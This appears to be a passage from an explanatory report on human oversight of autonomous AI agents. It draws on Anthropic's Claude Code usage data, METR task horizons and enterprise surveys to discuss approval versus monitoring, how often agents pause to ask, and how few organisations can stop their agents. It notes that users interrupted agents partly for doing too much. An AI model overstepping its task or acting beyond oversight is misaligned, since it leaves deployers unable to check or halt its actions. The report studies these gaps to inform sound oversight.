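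Anthropic's comparison with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing, because that horizon is for 50% success. The slope that Zhao fitted implies a horizon of a little under an hour at 80% success, and the agent would usually finish a task of that length faster than a person would. The overhang may be small at the success rates most companies need.

People step in less often on complicated tasks than on simple ones. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may account for a larger share of the complex tasks. A horizon limit would reverse this pattern by bringing people in mainly for the long jobs.

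Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), and 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how often it should have asked and didn't, so deployers can't rely on its questions in place of checks.

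About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The second figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results. Oversight may work less well in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

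Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, noting that experienced users shift to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since such rules would make its product slower to use. Its data also don't show that the shift makes the work safer.

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that average use was 20 hours a week, which leaves plenty of time for unwatched work. In an August VentureBeat survey, 56% of companies with autonomous agents said they let agents make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or would within a year. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 75% in July. A drop that large within a month may partly reflect who answered, but it suggests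 that some companies are becoming more cautious.

None of these sources records how long the delegated tasks would have taken a person, so they can't show how often deployers give a model tasks longer than its horizon.

People watching an agent also need a way to stop it, and many companies seem to lack one. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that only 17.5% of the organisations surveyed could interrupt their agents automatically, and 12.5% fully tracked what the agents did. Salt Security, which ran the survey, sells security software and so has a reason to stress the problem.
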